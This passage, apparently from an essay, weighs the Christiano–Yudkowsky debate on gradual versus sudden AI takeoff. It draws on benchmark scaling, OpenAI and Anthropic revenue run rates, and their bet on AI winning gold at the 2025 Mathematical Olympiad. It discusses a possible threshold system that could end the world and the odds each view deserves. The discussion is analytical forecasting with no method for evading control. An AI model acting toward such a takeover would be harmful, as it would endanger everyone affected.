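| 3% | 54% |

The model improves by the same proportion each time, but its score goes from almost nothing to more than half. Customers whose work resembles the test would also see a sudden jump. Customers with two-step tasks would see their success rate rise from 58 percent to 94 percent over the same period, and customers who have a person check each step would mainly notice fewer corrections. A large economy contains all these kinds of work, so its total gain is spread over a longer time than the gain on any one test.

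The test may also measure a skill that few people pay for, because it uses unfamiliar puzzle games. The ability to work out unknown rules ought to help with other tasks, but even where it does, a company still has to try the new model, change its procedures and decide whether to trust the results. Those delays can turn a sudden improvement in the model into a gradual increase in sales.

The difference between scores and value can also count against Christiano's argument. An Astral Codex Ten post describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, and when it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes. A later plot of the right measure would show the same rate of progress throughout. Epoch's index could therefore rise steadily and AI could still change the world very suddenly at some higher score.

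The sales figures show faint signs of this steepening. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined run rate grew 3.3-fold in 2024, 4.1-fold in 2025 and 4.5-fold in the first ten or eleven months of 2026, while the index kept rising at about the same pace. Each point on the index has therefore come with a larger proportional rise in revenue than before. Better marketing, or businesses growing used to the technology, could explain this as easily as a threshold could.

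### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a disagreement they could state in numbers, about how well an AI would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In this yearly contest, school students attempt six hard problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would perform well enough for a gold medal in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4 percent chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent for the gold medal.

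Yudkowsky won. In 2024, Google's systems reached the silver standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of gold, but needed up to three days for some problems. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five of the six problems. OpenAI's model worked under the students' time limits and without tools, according to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025). Both companies scored 35 points out of 42, as Willison (2025) reports in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

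Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, so it doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favor. Christiano had agreed in advance to that much "epistemic credit", though he later said that observers could reasonably update less, because neither man had thought about the question very carefully. He had also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to 50 percent. He would take it as a sign that progress depends more on engineering effort and on what people choose to work on than on gradually building larger models.

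That is a large shift, considering how little he thought the bet could show about the market argument. Few people had invested in proving theorems by computer, and there was not much money in it, so a jump there would be weak evidence about crowded and valuable fields. He also had almost no earlier trend to extrapolate. By 2025 the excuse that the field was neglected had become weaker, because the winners were general language models that could reason at length, from companies competing hard to build them.

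A medal also has a cutoff, so a modest improvement can look like a leap. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that 35 points was just enough for gold. The five problems that the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved. If the fifth problem had been slightly harder, the same models might have missed the medal, in which case Christiano would have won the bet.

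### How far the record separates the two views

In 2021 Christiano argued that if the world could end out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should also come out of nowhere. OpenAI and Anthropic now have a combined annual revenue run rate above $100 billion, but they reached it gradually. Customers had been buying weaker versions for six years, and even the jump in sales after ChatGPT was only a small part of the growth.

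But Yudkowsky had not predicted that such products would appear suddenly. Christiano recognized this during the conversation, saying his main update was that Yudkowsky didn't really expect anybody to come out of nowhere with a model that could earn a lot of money, even if somebody might do so with a model that could end the world. Yudkowsky thinks that regulation and reluctance limit what models earn, and that the decisive system is the first one past some threshold, so ordinary sales can continue until that system is built.

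Probabilities can show how much the sales should count as evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that gradual sales had a 90 percent chance if Christiano is right and a 50 percent chance if Yudkowsky is right. Someone who began with even odds should now favor Christiano by 9 to 5, a confidence of about 64 percent.

Even this may overstate the evidence. Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether he would be surprised if, ten years on, AI was a pretty big deal but there was still no "crazy AGI". Yudkowsky said he would be mildly surprised. He suggested such a world might have self-driving cars, a much better Codex and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI companions. If gradual sales had a 75 percent chance on his view, the odds would be only 1.2 to 1.

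Each further year of growing sales does not multiply the odds by another 1.8. If Yudkowsky is right about a threshold near the strong system, and sales were gradual in 2024, they were likely to be gradual in 2025 too, because the threshold was still ahead. The years are therefore close to a single observation. The Olympiad result, taken at face value, would cancel the evidence from sales, since a factor of two in Yudkowsky's favor turns 1.8 to 1 into 0.9 to 1. Sales deserve more weight than the Olympiad here, because the market argument is about what people build when they can profit from it.

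The sales record shows that anyone who expected AI to earn almost nothing until it matched people at everything was wrong, as was anyone who expected language models to remain a curiosity. It also counts against Christiano's numbers. If he is right that weaker versions come first, but revenue doubles every six months instead of every year, the same sequence of versions takes half as long and people have half as much time to react to each one.

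Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that if world output grew by 10 percent in a single year, and AI was clearly the cause, it would look much more like Christiano's prediction coming true, though Yudkowsky's view didn't rule it out. Christiano thought such growth was very likely before any catastrophe, but worried that it might come too late to be helpful as evidence. In late 2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic equals about 0.1 percent of world output.
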